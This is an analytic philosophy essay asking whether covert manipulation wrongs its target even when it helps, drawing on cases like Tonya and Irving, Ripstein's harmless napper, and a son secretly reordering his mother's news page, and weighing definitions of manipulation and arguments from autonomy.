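# Whether Covert Manipulation Wrongs People Even When It Serves Their Interests

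## Being wronged without being harmed

Manipulation is influence that works neither by giving people good reasons nor by force or threat. Everyday examples include guilt trips, calculated flattery and playing on somebody's fears, though philosophers disagree about exactly what counts. Some manipulation is also covert, meaning that the target does not know that the influence exists, or how it works, what it is for, or who is behind it. For a long time philosophers discussed manipulation mostly in connection with consent, above all in medicine, where a patient's agreement to an operation seems worth little if a doctor manipulated the patient into giving it. More recently they have asked what is wrong with manipulation as such. When manipulation leaves people worse off, that harm is at least part of what is wrong with it. But when it leaves them better off, it is much less clear what they could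 object to.

*The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026) describes a difficult case. Tonya has decided, after her own reflection, to leave an abusive partner, but now she feels drawn to go back. Irving manipulates her into sticking to her decision. The entry does not specify his method, but suppose he uses one of the common tactics it lists and keeps turning her attention to something she fears about going back, feeding the fear until it is stronger than the facts warrant. Suppose also that she notices none of this, stays away, and is better off for it.

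Tonya can hardly complain about the outcome, and she can't complain that Irving pushed his own ideal on her, because leaving was her idea. Yet she might well be angry if she learned years later how he had manipulated her, and it is not obvious that her anger would be a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry finds it plausible that Irving did not act wrongly on balance, but also that it would have been morally preferable for him to help her without manipulation. If that is right, something other than harm to Tonya counted against his tactic.

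Irving's act was paternalistic. Paternalism is interfering with people or steering them for their own good instead of leaving the matter to their own judgment. The usual objection is that it overrides autonomy, which is governing one's own life by one's own reflection and values. That objection is hard to apply to Tonya's case because Irving was reinforcing a choice she had made autonomously.

The same puzzle arises in the public policy debate over nudges. A nudge steers people by changing how a choice looks to them, without removing any option or greatly altering what the options cost. A cafeteria manager who puts the healthier food at eye level is nudging. So is a surgeon who cites a 90 per cent survival rate rather than a 10 per cent death rate, because patients seem more likely to choose the operation when they hear the survival rate. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who introduced the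 term, recommended nudges to governments as a form of libertarian paternalism. Critics who call some nudges manipulative do not withdraw the objection when told that the nudges benefit people, and the entry reports few if any defences of the claim that manipulation is wrong only when it harms its target.

### A wrong that does no harm

To harm people is to make them worse off than they would otherwise have been. To wrong them is to fail to give them what one owes them, so that they in particular have a complaint. Harms and wrongs usually occur together, but one can occur without the other. If a baker opens a better shop across the road from an existing one and puts it out of business, the owner of the old shop is harmed but not wronged.

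The legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein, in *Beyond the Harm Principle* (2006), gives an example of a wrong without harm that doesn't involve influencing anyone's mind. A stranger lets himself into your home while you are out and takes a nap in your bed. His tools don't damage the lock. He puts his own sheets and pillowcase over yours, wears a hairnet and hypoallergenic, lint-free pyjamas, and is too light to cause any wear to the mattress. He leaves everything clean. If you also never find out, he hasn't harmed you in any ordinary sense.

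Ripstein was writing about criminal law and arguing against John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which allows the state to restrict conduct only to prevent harm to others. Most liberals would want the law to forbid the nap even though it harms no one, and Ripstein concluded that the harm principle should give way to a principle protecting people's independence from one another. We can accept the moral point without accepting his conclusion about the law. You were entitled to decide who sleeps in your bed, and the stranger did not ask. He would still have wronged you if he had also done you some good, such as fixing a dripping tap on his way out.

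People who think that wrongs must reduce to harms can reply in several ways. They can look for a small harm that the story overlooks, such as a trace of wear or dirt, but Ripstein's fussy details are meant to rule out such harms, and more details can be added if needed. Or they can compare the nap to pollution, where a single discharge may make no noticeable difference but thousands of them poison a river. However, a thousand spotless, undetected naps do as little damage as one. Spena (2010), in *Harmless Rapes?*, quotes Ripstein's answer that his nap is not one of many small causes that combine to produce a serious harm.

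The feelings you would have if you knew about the act do not harm you, because you do not know. Nor do they explain why the act is wrong. Spena endorses an argument to this effect by the legal philosophers John Gardner and Stephen Shute, who made it about a far graver case, the rape of an unconscious woman who never learns of it. Victims who do learn of such a thing feel violated. If that feeling were all that was wrong with the act, it would have no basis, and the victim would be irrational. Her distress makes sense because the act was already a wrong. The same holds, at much lower stakes, for a householder's outrage about the nap.

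A stronger reply appeals to risk. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer suggested that an act can be wrong because it was likely to harm someone, even if it didn't. Strangers who break into houses often frighten people or take things, and even Ripstein's careful napper might have met you coming home early. Spena responds that the case can be built so that harm is unlikely from the start. If the stranger knows for certain that you are on another continent, he still seems to be trespassing, and you still seem to be the person with standing to object.

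A defender of the reply could also argue that everyone needs a rule against entering houses uninvited because people would live in fear without one. Gardner and Shute justify criminal penalties for harmless wrongs in roughly this way. The argument may well give everyone a sound reason to want the rule, but it doesn't explain why the complaint about this particular nap belongs to you and not to the public at large.

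Spena, however, thinks Ripstein has shown only that a narrow notion of harm is inadequate. He thinks a wider notion would cover cases like the nap. The word can be used that way, but if the stranger "harms" you simply by using what is yours without asking, then the wrong explains the harm, and he can harm you in this sense without making your life worse. The narrower usage is more helpful for thinking about manipulation, because the dispute is about whether a person whose life has gone better can still have a complaint.

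One could also doubt that Irving's help was a benefit. *On Leaving Well Enough Alone*, a 2012 conference paper, discusses the heroine of the French film *Amélie*, who secretly arranges other people's happiness. She engineers a love affair, and she convinces a widow that the husband who abandoned her had wanted to reconcile before he died. According to the paper, these people would have had "a fair complaint" had they known, and such well-meant meddling is worth studying because it may show what is wrong with manipulation that involves no harm or exploitation.

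The paper's explanation partly withdraws the claim that the tricked person benefits. It holds that things such as love and pleasure are good for a person only if she is willing to have them, and she may be unwilling to have them by way of a trick. In that case, Amélie has given her nothing of value. On this account, whether Irving's help was good for Tonya depends on whether she would have accepted help of that kind. If she would have, the case raises no difficulty, just as a surprise party raises none. If she would not have, the account implies that his help did her no good. That is hard to believe, because she has stayed out of an abusive home and is safer whether or not she approves of the method. Even if the account is right, an unwanted good may leave her no worse off than before, so her complaint would still need explaining.

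*On Leaving Well Enough Alone* also distinguishes doing wrong from wronging somebody. Even if Irving broke a general moral rule against interfering with people's pursuit of what they want, it would not follow that he wronged Tonya, because an act can be wrong without giving the person it affects any special complaint. An account of what is objectionable about hidden help therefore has to explain why Tonya in particular has a complaint.

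### Absolute, pro tanto and presumptive wrongs

Irving may have been right to manipulate Tonya even though he wronged her. If manipulation is never permissible, he should have let her go back if honest talk could not stop her. Few philosophers accept this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry includes a different case with the same two characters, in which Tonya has hidden a bomb in a city and Irving is an FBI interrogator trying to find it before it explodes. Forbidding him to manipulate her seems as unappealing as Kant's notorious ban on all lying.

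A pro tanto wrong has a feature that always counts against it, though other considerations can outweigh that feature. On this reading, Irving had a real reason not to manipulate Tonya and a stronger reason to do it. Because the weaker reason still counts when outweighed, he should have tried an honest conversation first, and perhaps he owes her an explanation once she is safe.

A presumptive (or "prima facie") wrong is an act that is wrong unless something about the case removes the objection altogether. A feint in a football match is trickery, but the defender who falls for it has no complaint at all, not even a small one that the value of the game outweighs. If Irving's case is like that, perhaps because he was only holding Tonya to her own decision, then he did nothing that calls for regret or apology.

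To tell a pro tanto wrong from a defeated presumption, suppose that an honest conversation would work exactly as well for Irving as manipulating her. If manipulating her is a pro tanto wrong, he has a moral reason to choose the conversation. If the presumption against manipulation has no force here, he has no moral reason to prefer either. The entry suggests that a combined view may be more plausible, and the philosopher Marcia Baron has defended one along these lines. On this view, there is always a presumption against manipulation, which is completely defeated in some settings, and in all others manipulation is a wrong that other considerations can outweigh.

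In the encyclopedia article *Manipulation*, Todd (2013) counts manipulation as prima facie wrong, meaning that it is permissible only with an excuse or a justification. By this definition, Irving needed an excuse or justification for what he did to Tonya, even though he has a good one. But the definition leaves open whether a good justification outweighs the objection to manipulation or removes it, and whether Tonya still has a complaint depends on the answer.

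### A wrong in itself or a risk

There are two competing answers to the question about Tonya. The first is that hidden influence wrongs its target even when the benefit is certain, because the complaint is about what the manipulator did to her, whatever the outcome. The second is that every sound objection concerns what might go wrong. Irving might have misjudged the partner, or Tonya. His tactic might have left her more fearful in general. She might have found out and stopped trusting the people she most needed, or he might have got away with it and used the same methods for worse ends. On this second view, Tonya would have no complaint if there were no such risks.

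This second position, the risk view, is more careful than the claim that manipulation is wrong only when it does harm, because taking a risk with someone else's life can be wrong even if it turns out well. The risk view fits well with welfarism, the view that acts and policies should be judged only by their effects on how well people's lives go. But a person can hold the risk view about manipulation without being a welfarist about everything.

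Ordinary cases cannot settle which of the two answers is right, because both imply that much the same acts are wrong. Real manipulators make mistakes, and many are serving themselves, so two people may agree that a real Irving did wrong while one objects to the danger and the other to the act. Separating the answers requires a case without the dangers. Suppose Irving knows for certain that going back would ruin Tonya's life and that his tactic will work without side effects. She will never find out, nobody will copy him, and he will never do it again. On the risk view, she no longer has a complaint. If she still seems to have one, that is evidence that the act itself wrongs her, although a lifetime of dealing with fallible manipulators may make it hard to take the stipulations seriously.

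Irving must have this certainty when he acts. If he was merely lucky, he took a risk, and defenders of the risk view can blame him for taking it. Spena holds that describing a case in which harm is unlikely is enough to show that an act's wrongness does not depend on its consequences. He criticises Gardner and Shute for adding the condition that the act never comes to light, arguing that a law against acts which by definition nobody discovers could deter no one. That is a fair point about criminal law, but in the dispute about manipulation even a small remaining risk would undermine the comparison, because defenders of the risk view could object to the manipulation on the basis of that risk.

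Calling covert manipulation "wrong in itself" means that the objection to it does not depend on bad results or the danger of them. Such a wrong can be pro tanto, which means that stronger reasons can outweigh it. Someone who thinks that Irving wronged Tonya can consistently think that he should do the same tomorrow if nothing else would keep her safe. The risk view, for its part, may rule out nearly all hidden help if people are poor enough judges of what is good for others, and worse judges when nobody can check them. The two sides could then agree about almost every actual case and still disagree about whether Irving owes Tonya anything afterwards.

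## What counts as covert manipulation when the aim is to help

Irving hid less from Tonya than he might have. She knew he was talking to her about her partner, and she probably knew he wanted her to stay away, but she didn't know he was feeding her fear on purpose. Another manipulator might have hidden his aim as well, or worked through someone else so that she never learned he was involved.

### Four things to hide

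Sometimes people do not know that anything is influencing them. A café owner who wants her customers to linger may play music so softly that most of them never notice it.

More often people notice the influence but not how it works. Cohen (2025) gives the example of toothpaste in *An Elusive Concept*. Manufacturers add titanium dioxide, a white pigment that does nothing to clean teeth, because buyers half-consciously assume that a white paste will make their teeth white. Buyers can see the colour and know that the company wants their money, but they don't know how the colour affects their judgement.

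The purpose can be hidden even when everything else is open. In another of Cohen's examples, David tells Dina that she should come to a party because people who could help her career will be there. His claim is true and his advice is good, but he hopes Dina will bring a friend he wants to date.

People can also hide who is exerting the influence. A woman whose father never listens to her about his health may ask his oldest friend to suggest a check-up as though it were the friend's own idea. The father hears an honest argument and knows what it is for, but he doesn't know it comes from his daughter.

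One act can hide several of these things, and they don't all matter equally to the person who finds out. If Dina learns of David's hopes, she may think less of him, but she has no reason to regret going to the party, because the people there are still worth meeting. If Tonya learns that Irving inflated her fear, she has reason to reconsider her decision, because the exaggeration influenced it.

An influence can also go unnoticed without being hidden. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, mentions a nurse who assists at an operation. The patient may never notice what she does for him, but she conceals nothing and nobody would call her a manipulator. As Cohen points out, people have no general duty to tell one another their intentions, so keeping quiet about a purpose is often not even deceptive.

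### Must manipulation be hidden?

Some writers treat hiddenness as the defining feature of manipulation. In 1981, the political theorist Alan Ware described manipulation as influence whose workings the target does not know or does not understand. The best-known recent version comes from Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, who wrote in 2019 that "manipulation is hidden influence". They mean that the target isn't conscious of the influence and could not easily become conscious of it by trying to work out what was affecting her decision. Klenk notes that they also hold that, strictly speaking, a manipulator succeeds only if the target stays unaware.

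Manipulation can be open, as some nagging shows. A teenager who asks for a new phone twenty times a day hides nothing, and the parent who finally buys it knows what the teenager did. Guilt trips can be just as open. Klenk borrows a case from the philosopher Anne Barnhill in which Janice has booked a holiday in New York and her father, Mike, thinks the city is too dangerous. All weekend he tells her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes. She feels terrible and cancels the trip.

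One way to save the definition is to require that the intention be hidden, even if the influence is not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives two versions. Radim Belohrad holds that manipulators always project intentions that differ from their real ones, while Gregory Whitfield requires only that their methods leave them able to deny their intentions. The teenager is a problem for both, since everyone in the house knows what he wants and he wouldn't deny it.

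Klenk also objects that if manipulation has to be hidden, a buyer who sees through a car salesman's appeal to his pride has not been the target of manipulation, even though the salesman did what he would have done to a less alert customer. Klenk thinks this wrongly makes the existence of manipulation depend on the buyer, and encourages people to blame victims for not paying attention. This objection is weaker than the counterexamples. A speaker has not persuaded a listener who remains unconvinced, and Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum can likewise say that the salesman tried to manipulate the buyer and failed. They can still blame the salesman for trying.

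Covert manipulation is influence that is both hidden and manipulative. The teenager's nagging is manipulative but open, while the nurse's influence goes unnoticed but isn't manipulative. We can therefore assess the ethics of hidden help without claiming that all manipulation is hidden, but we still have to explain what makes influence manipulative.

### Effects on the target's thinking

A common suggestion is that manipulation bypasses reason. The philosopher Eric Cave developed a version of this view for what he calls motive manipulation, which works on motives that operate without a person's awareness rather than on her concerns, the things she consciously favours. *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (Gorin 2014) retells Cave's example of two people on their way to a play. One of them triggers the other's buried compulsion to check the stove, and they turn back and miss the performance,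 as he intended.

Cave rightly did not claim that all manipulation works like this. Gorin imagines a candidate for president who doubts that God exists but quotes Scripture at every rally to win over religious voters. His trick works only because the voters reason about what they hear and conclude that he is like them. A looser definition that covered any influence that doesn't work by argument would include far too much. Cohen lists smiling at a clerk and dressing smartly for a job interview, which influence people without argument but which hardly anyone would call manipulative.

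Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, gave a more discriminating account, in which beliefs, desires and emotions each have ideals that we try to meet. Beliefs should be true, and the ones we attend to should be relevant to the matter at hand. Our strongest desire should be for what we believe we have most reason to do. Emotions should fit the facts and draw our attention to what is important. To act manipulatively is to try to make someone fall short of these ideals, or fall further short than she already does.

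On Noggle's account, whether influence is manipulative depends on its direction rather than its method. If you describe starving children to me in vivid detail so that I will give their suffering the weight you think it deserves, you have not manipulated me, even though you appealed to my feelings. Noggle calls this non-rational counselling. A psychologist who uses conditioning to bring a patient's desires into line with the patient's own beliefs is also counselling in this sense, but using the same conditioning to push the desires away from those beliefs would be manipulation.

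But people disagree about which fears are excessive and which facts are relevant. Noggle goes by the standards of the person doing the influencing, as we do with lies. Someone who sincerely preaches that the earth is flat isn't lying, and someone who sincerely tries to improve your state of mind isn't manipulating you, however mistaken he is. This rule has awkward results. In Barnhill's story, Mike thinks that Janice ought to feel extremely guilty for worrying her parents, so by Noggle's rule his guilt trip is not manipulative. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, describes a racist school principal who talks down to a student from an oppressed group in order to frighten her, and who sincerely believes that she should feel afraid. By Noggle's rule, he isn't manipulating her either. Noggle can still condemn the principal for his racism, and he says that a sincere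 racist may do worse things than a manipulator. But it is still odd that the principal would count as a manipulator only if his opinions were better. Other philosophers, including Jason Hanna, avoid this problem by asking whether the state of mind the influencer tries to produce is actually faulty, whatever he thinks of it.

Some manipulators also seem to cause no fault in the person they manipulate. Cohen describes a beggar who follows a family until they enter an expensive chocolate shop, then approaches the father while his wallet is out and his children are watching. The beggar plainly manipulates him, even though the father often gives to charity, has no objection to giving now, and acts on his own values.

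Noggle has since widened the account. His Mistake Account, from a 2025 book that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry discusses, defines manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake. Such mistakes include false beliefs, excessive fears and akrasia, which means acting against one's own better judgement. Including akrasia lets the account cover tactics that pressure people without deceiving them. A parent who gives in to nagging while still thinking that the child shouldn't have the phone has made this kind of mistake. The entry reports doubts about whether pressure really works through akrasia. These doubts are understandable, because a parent may sensibly decide that some peace is worth allowing the phone, and the teenager has still nagged her into it.

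### The manipulator's attitude to reasons

Gorin argues that a person can manipulate others by giving them only good reasons. Suppose I plan to tell you an enormous lie in two months. To make sure you will believe it, I spend those months giving you sound advice and making true claims that you can check. Then I have to leave the country and never tell the lie. You were right to trust what I said, your reasoning worked as it should, and you are better off for the advice. If you later read about my plan in my diary, you would still think I had been manipulating you.

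Gorin defines manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons, and Cohen sets out the definition in full. One person manipulates another if he deliberately gets her to do something, without coercing her, and any one of four conditions holds. He may believe she lacks sufficient reason to do it. He may believe she has sufficient reason but not be motivated by it, as with the two months of good advice. He may be motivated by her reason but deliberately lead her to act on a different one. Or he may use a means that does not reliably track reasons, such as background music or the way he frames a statistic.

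According to Cohen, the last condition is too broad. A friendly pat on the shoulder encourages a colleague without tracking her reasons for being encouraged, but it is not manipulation. The definition also misses some cases of manipulation. In one example, Michael advises Rachel to take a master's degree until the job market improves. He gives this advice because it is excellent, and he explains the reasons for it. But he intends to do the same himself, and he has noticed that Rachel compulsively does the opposite of whatever he does. He keeps his face straight and his voice flat so that she won't guess his plan. Cohen thinks Michael is manipulating Rachel, although he has no ulterior motive and wants her to act on the reasons he gives her.

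Klenk thinks the mark of manipulation is carelessness. He defines a manipulator as someone who tries to get another person to do, think or feel something, without caring whether the method used will reveal to her any reasons she has for it. A manipulator may still care a great deal whether she has such reasons. Klenk's examples include parents of small children and officials who design nudges. They often want what is best for the people they influence, but they choose methods for their effectiveness. If a method also helps people see why they should act, that is a side effect.

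This is a useful description of much paternalism, but it also applies to a host who dims the lights to relax his guests without caring whether dim light shows them any reason to relax. Klenk could accept that result, because he doesn't define manipulation as wrong and suspects it is often permissible. Michael's case is harder for him to explain. Michael takes great care that Rachel should see her reasons, and keeps a straight face so that nothing will distract her from them, so if Cohen is right that he manipulates her, manipulation can be careful.

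Cohen finds problems with each definition he examines and stops looking for one. He treats manipulation as a cluster concept, with several typical features, none of them necessary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry lists features that include getting into the target's head, exploiting her psychological weaknesses, lacking transparency, having effects she doesn't want, and departing from what one would expect in the situation. The more of these features an influence has, and the more strongly it has them, the more fitting it is to compare the target to a mechanism that someone is operating. The concept has vague boundaries and many borderline cases.

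Cohen's account of manipulation sets no strict conditions, so it is hard to find a counterexample to it, but a surprise party comes close. The organisers study their friend's habits, mislead her about her evening and steer her to the right place at the right time, yet few people would call them manipulators. Cohen could reply that they are mild manipulators, since he doesn't think manipulation is even typically bad. His account is less helpful when people disagree about a case, because they can agree on all its features and still weigh them differently.

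### Three ways of helping in secret

These disagreements matter more in some helpful cases than in others.

A man who has drunk too much is about to drive home. His sister tells him, falsely, that the police are stopping every car on the bridge, and he takes a taxi.

Another man keeps putting off seeing a doctor about a mole. His wife knows that he ought to go and that sad films leave him full of dread. Without telling him why, she suggests one in which a young father dies in a car crash. The next morning, still gloomy, he books the appointment. He was right to book it, although the film gave him no reason to.

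Vera reads the news every morning on a page that her son set up for her. Without telling her, he reorders the stories so that careful reporting appears above rumour, corrections appear next to the articles they correct, and the best arguments on each side of a dispute appear together. He adds and removes nothing. Nothing on the page describes how the stories are ordered, and Vera has never wondered about it. After some months she weighs evidence better and draws sounder conclusions, by standards she accepts. She doesn't know that the order is influencing her, how it does so, what it is meant to achieve, or that her son chose it.

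The table shows whether each helper counts as a manipulator under each definition.

| Definition of manipulation | The lie about the police | The sad film | The reordered news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Yes, unless he could easily have checked | Yes | Yes |
| Bypassing reason | No, because he reasons from a false premise | Yes, if the dread works on him unconsciously | Only over what she reads first |
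| Inducing faulty beliefs, desires or emotions | Yes | Yes | No |
| Inducing mistakes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Failing to track reasons | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Carelessness about revealing reasons | Yes | Yes | Depends on what the son is aiming at |
| Cluster of features | Weakly | Strongly | Borderline |

The sister's lie is a less obvious case of manipulation than it looks, because Cohen does not think that all deception is manipulation. In his example, a grumpy man tells a stranger that he doesn't know the way to the market, to avoid a conversation. That lie takes no insight into the stranger's mind. The sister's lie is only a little more elaborate, since she has guessed that the police will worry her brother more than the danger will. On most of the definitions, though, she has manipulated him. She fits Gorin's third condition exactly, because she is motivated by her brother's safety but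 gets him to act on his worry about the police.

Under Noggle's 1996 rule, the wife counts as a manipulator only if she herself regards her husband's dread as excessive. If she thinks a man with a strange mole should feel exactly that much dread, and that the film will help him feel it, she is offering him non-rational counselling, even though the film, the mood and the appointment would be the same in both cases.

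Gorin objects that Noggle's account leaves out paternalistic manipulation, because a paternalist tries to bring about behaviour she thinks is well supported by reasons. The lie and the film show that this objection is too hasty. The sister wants her brother to behave sensibly, but she uses a false belief to get him to do so, and Noggle's ideals apply to beliefs as well as behaviour. In a footnote, Noggle also discusses benevolent manipulators who put someone in a worse state of mind as a step towards a better one.

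Vera's son is different because he never puts her into a worse state of mind. On Noggle's account, this is counselling, because he is pointing her towards what is relevant. Cohen agrees that some influence of this kind is innocent, such as highlighting a text so that a reader can find the main ideas. But a reader who sees highlighting knows that somebody has been through the text before her, and Vera has no such clue.

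Arranging true statements can also be plainly manipulative. In another of Cohen's examples, you want a colleague to be furious with Y over a blunder that was Z's. You know he will suspect Y at once, so you report the facts accurately but name Z only several sentences later, when he is too angry with Y to calm down entirely. *Defining Manipulation* describes a social media platform whose artificial intelligence learns which videos its users are most likely to click on, in order to keep them engaged. What comes first can feed anger or hold attention as easily as it can improve someone's reasoning. Like these manipulators, the son uses order to influence someone, but he does so in a way that helps his mother to think.

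Gorin's definition gives no clear answer about Vera's son. Position on a page doesn't reliably track reasons, because people read whatever is at the top, whether or not it deserves to be read. That satisfies Gorin's fourth condition. But the son chose the order to match the quality of the reporting, so it is strange to accuse him of deliberately failing to track reasons. Gorin discusses a similar case, in which a doctor frames a statistic so that a severely depressed patient can make the choice that fits her own considered judgement. He counts this as manipulation but thinks it is not even pro tanto wrong, partly because the patient is not responding properly to reasons. Vera isn't ill, so that excuse doesn't apply to her son.

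Klenk's definition also leaves room for dispute, because the son has two aims and the definition gives a different result for each. He wants Vera to believe what the evidence supports, and he has chosen a method that reveals her reasons for believing it, which is the opposite of careless. But he also wants her to read a certain report first, and he doesn't mind that the report's position does nothing to show her why she should.

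Only the hidden-influence definition clearly counts Vera's case as manipulation. Its supporters and Noggle's can agree about every fact in the case and still disagree about whether covertly improving someone's thinking is manipulation. Cohen (2025), in *Manipulation as Conceptual Metaphor*, gives a reason to doubt that a sharper definition would settle this. He argues that rational persuasion and influence without argument are often two aspects of the same act. Each article on Vera's page gives her reasons, while the order of the articles influences her without giving her any.

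It may not matter much whether we call the son a manipulator. Barnhill has suggested that in applied ethics it is often less important to define manipulation than to find the feature that prompts the accusation and ask whether it is objectionable. The lie causes a false belief and the film a misplaced dread, and someone could object to those effects alone. Vera is left with no false belief or misplaced feeling, so if she has a complaint, it must be about the secrecy or about her son taking charge of her attention without asking.

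### Does manipulation have to be bad for its target?

Barnhill's definition might seem to rule out helpful manipulation altogether. Like Noggle, she defines manipulation as influence that makes someone fall short of the ideals for belief, desire or emotion, but she adds that the person must fall short in ways "typically not in her self-interest" or likely not to be in her self-interest in the present context (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

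Because of the word "typically", the clause can cover manipulation that helps its target. False beliefs about what is happening on the road are typically bad for drivers, so the sister's lie counts as manipulation even though it did her brother good. Only one half of the clause has to apply, and the first half concerns what usually happens. But this result depends on how we describe the way her brother fell short. We could also say that he had a false belief that stopped him from driving drunk, and having that kind of false belief is usually good for a driver. Neither half of the clause would then apply, and the sister would not be a manipulator. The clause doesn't specify which description to use.

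If we read Barnhill's clause strictly, influence that benefits its target is never manipulation, but the moral question remains. The brother could still ask whether his sister wronged him when she lied, just as a man whose neighbour took his spare ladder could complain even if "theft" were defined to cover only things the owner needs. The philosopher Allen Wood argues more generally against building moral conclusions into such words. If "manipulation" simply meant wrongful influence, as "murder" means wrongful killing, we would have to decide whether an act was wrong before calling it manipulation, and we could no longer use the word to identify the facts that make it wrong. Most philosophers who write about manipulation agree with him at least that far. Barnhill's clause is much milder than such a definition, since something can be bad for you without wronging you.

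### Mistakes that help

According to the encyclopedia entry, Noggle holds on the Mistake Account that manipulation is morally bad because the mistakes it induces are bad. The implications for helpful manipulation depend on why mistakes are bad.

Mistakes may be bad because of their results, since people with false beliefs and misplaced fears tend to get things wrong and suffer for it. But the man who believed his sister's lie got home safely because he was mistaken. If mistakes are bad only for their results, the only objection to her lie is that it might have misfired, for instance by sending him home drunk along a back road. This is a version of the risk view in which the risk comes from mistakes.

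Alternatively, a mistake may be bad simply as a mistake. A false belief is defective as a belief even if it happens to save your life, much as a badly reasoned proof is a bad proof even if its conclusion is true. Noggle's earlier paper suggests this view by tying the ideals for belief and desire to aims that any rational agent has, such as believing what is true and acting on the results of one's own reasoning. It treats an attempt to lead someone away from those ideals as a pro tanto wrong. On this reading, the good result of the sister's lie doesn't cancel what is bad about it, though she may still have been right to tell it.

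This second reading handles Tonya's case well. She was tempted to go back, against her considered judgement, so she was close to making a serious mistake of her own. Irving gave her an exaggerated fear, a smaller mistake that kept her from the larger one. That would explain why he seems to have acted rightly on balance, and also why an honest conversation would have been better, since it could have kept her away without any mistake on her part.

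It is less clear that the account gives Tonya a complaint. A misprinted timetable can give a traveller a false belief just as bad as one from a liar, but the traveller hasn't been manipulated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry raises a related worry, that people often experience manipulation as a violation, and the badness of a mistake seems the wrong sort of thing to explain this. Noggle can reply that the liar induced the traveller's mistake, while the printer merely made one. That difference is real, but it lies in what the liar did to the traveller, and the badness of mistakes does not explain why that should matter so much.

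Vera makes no mistake. Her beliefs are better supported than they were, she attends to what is relevant, and she acts on her own judgement. If manipulation is bad only because of the mistakes it causes, her son has done nothing bad to her. But if she found out, she might accept that all her conclusions were sound and still object that he had been deciding, every morning for months, what she would think about first.

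## Whether helpful manipulation undermines autonomy

Vera's objection to her son is about autonomy, and many philosophers would side with her for that reason. Sunstein (2025), in *Evaluating Manipulation*, gives two reasons why manipulation is wrong, one of which is that it fails to respect personal autonomy. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, thinks that even beneficial nudges may be undesirable on balance if they manipulate people in ways that undermine their autonomy.

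We can set out the argument behind such remarks in three premises:

1. A person's choice is autonomous only if the influences behind it are open to her own reflection.
2. Covert influence escapes her reflection.
3. Anyone who undermines a person's autonomous choice wrongs her, whatever she gains.

If all three premises are true, hidden influence on a person's choice wrongs her even when it helps her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry connects the first two. Many theories hold that autonomy requires critical reflection on oneself, and an influence that people don't notice seems to escape that reflection. The third premise matters most for helpful manipulation, because if it is true, Irving can't defend himself by pointing out how well things turned out for Tonya.

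### Does hidden influence escape reflection?

Premise 1 plausibly means that people must be able to reflect on an influence and resist it if they disapprove. Reading it to mean that they must actually reflect on whatever influences them is too strict, since hardly anyone reflects on buying the usual loaf of bread.

On that reading, though, some covert influence is still open to reflection. The man who wakes up gloomy after the sad film can ask himself why, and the film is the obvious answer. He can then consider whether feeling gloomy is a good reason to see a doctor. But he can't find out by reflecting that his wife picked the film for its effect on him. To condemn her, a defender of the argument has to count other people's plans among the influences that must be open to reflection. This has some merit, because he might well treat his gloom differently if he knew that someone had wanted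 him to feel it.

Vera's case fits premise 2 better. Examining her own thoughts wouldn't show her how the order of the stories affects them. But the page's earlier order also influenced her without her noticing. If unnoticed influence is enough to spoil a choice, her choices were already spoiled before her son rearranged the page. So are most people's, because hunger, weather and upbringing affect everyone in ways they don't notice. Walker (2014) argues in *Medical Ethics Needs a New View of Autonomy* that if autonomy should be respected, an account that gives no grounds for respecting it is suspect. An account on which people almost never choose autonomously would be open to this criticism, since it would be unclear what we were supposed to respect.

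The argument might be repaired using a remark by the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. He writes that manipulation, unlike coercion, doesn't interfere with a person's options but "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals". Perverting a process means making it go wrong, which takes more than hidden influence. The sister's lie about the police does this because her brother bases his decision on a false belief, and the sad film does too if the dread it produces is misplaced. But Raz's remark doesn't cover Vera, whose son has improved the way she reaches decisions, unless making the process partly his was enough to pervert it.

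### Three meanings of "autonomy"

It is hard to judge whether undermining autonomy always wrongs people without knowing what "autonomy" means. John Christman's survey of the literature, *Constructing the Inner Citadel* (1988), reports the philosopher Joel Feinberg's view that the word has four closely related meanings. Two of them are the capacity to govern oneself and the condition of doing so. A person can have the capacity without being in that condition. *The Value of Respect for Personal Autonomy* considers people who are competent and free but still act in ways that fall short of autonomy.

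To judge whether helpful manipulation undermines autonomy, we need to distinguish a person's capacity to reflect on her desires and choices, her exercise of that capacity in a particular choice, and her success in pursuing ends she has set for herself.

Manipulation can damage one of these while strengthening another. The brother who takes a taxi because of his sister's lie exercises his judgement on false information, but he is more likely to get home alive, which he wants. Vera's capacity to weigh evidence has improved, and if she wants to understand the news, she now does that better too.

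Suppose a man manages his wife's moods for ten years so that she always chooses what she would have judged best. She gets the career, the friends and the house that she wants. But his manipulation has given her so little practice in deciding what she wants that she is now bad at it.

If undermining autonomy means making people less successful in pursuing their own ends, premise 3 has little bearing on helpful manipulation, which usually makes them more successful. If it means damaging their capacity to reflect, premise 3 applies to the husband who manages his wife's moods for ten years, but not to a single lie or film that leaves that capacity unchanged. The argument covers ordinary cases of hidden help only if it is about the exercise of autonomy in a single choice, and if interfering with that exercise wrongs a person even when her capacity to reflect and her chances of achieving her ends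 both improve.

### Where a desire came from

Philosophers disagree about what makes a choice autonomous. One influential idea comes from Harry Frankfurt's work on free will. According to Todd, Frankfurt held that people act freely if they act on a desire that they want to have. A runner who is glad that she wants to run meets this condition, but a smoker who lights a cigarette while wishing he had no desire to smoke does not.

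If we apply this test to autonomy, Tonya passes easily. She wants to stay away from her partner, and she wants that desire to be stronger than her urge to go back. Irving strengthened her desire to stay away, so on this account he seems to have helped her act autonomously. The man with the mole also passes if he would rather be someone who sees a doctor promptly.

Gerald Dworkin gave a similar account but added the condition that people's endorsement of their desires must not itself result from manipulation or anything else that subverts their reflection. This makes no difference in Tonya's case, because she endorsed her desire to leave before Irving interfered. Dworkin's condition concerns how someone came to endorse a desire, and a manipulator can strengthen a desire the person already endorses without changing that.

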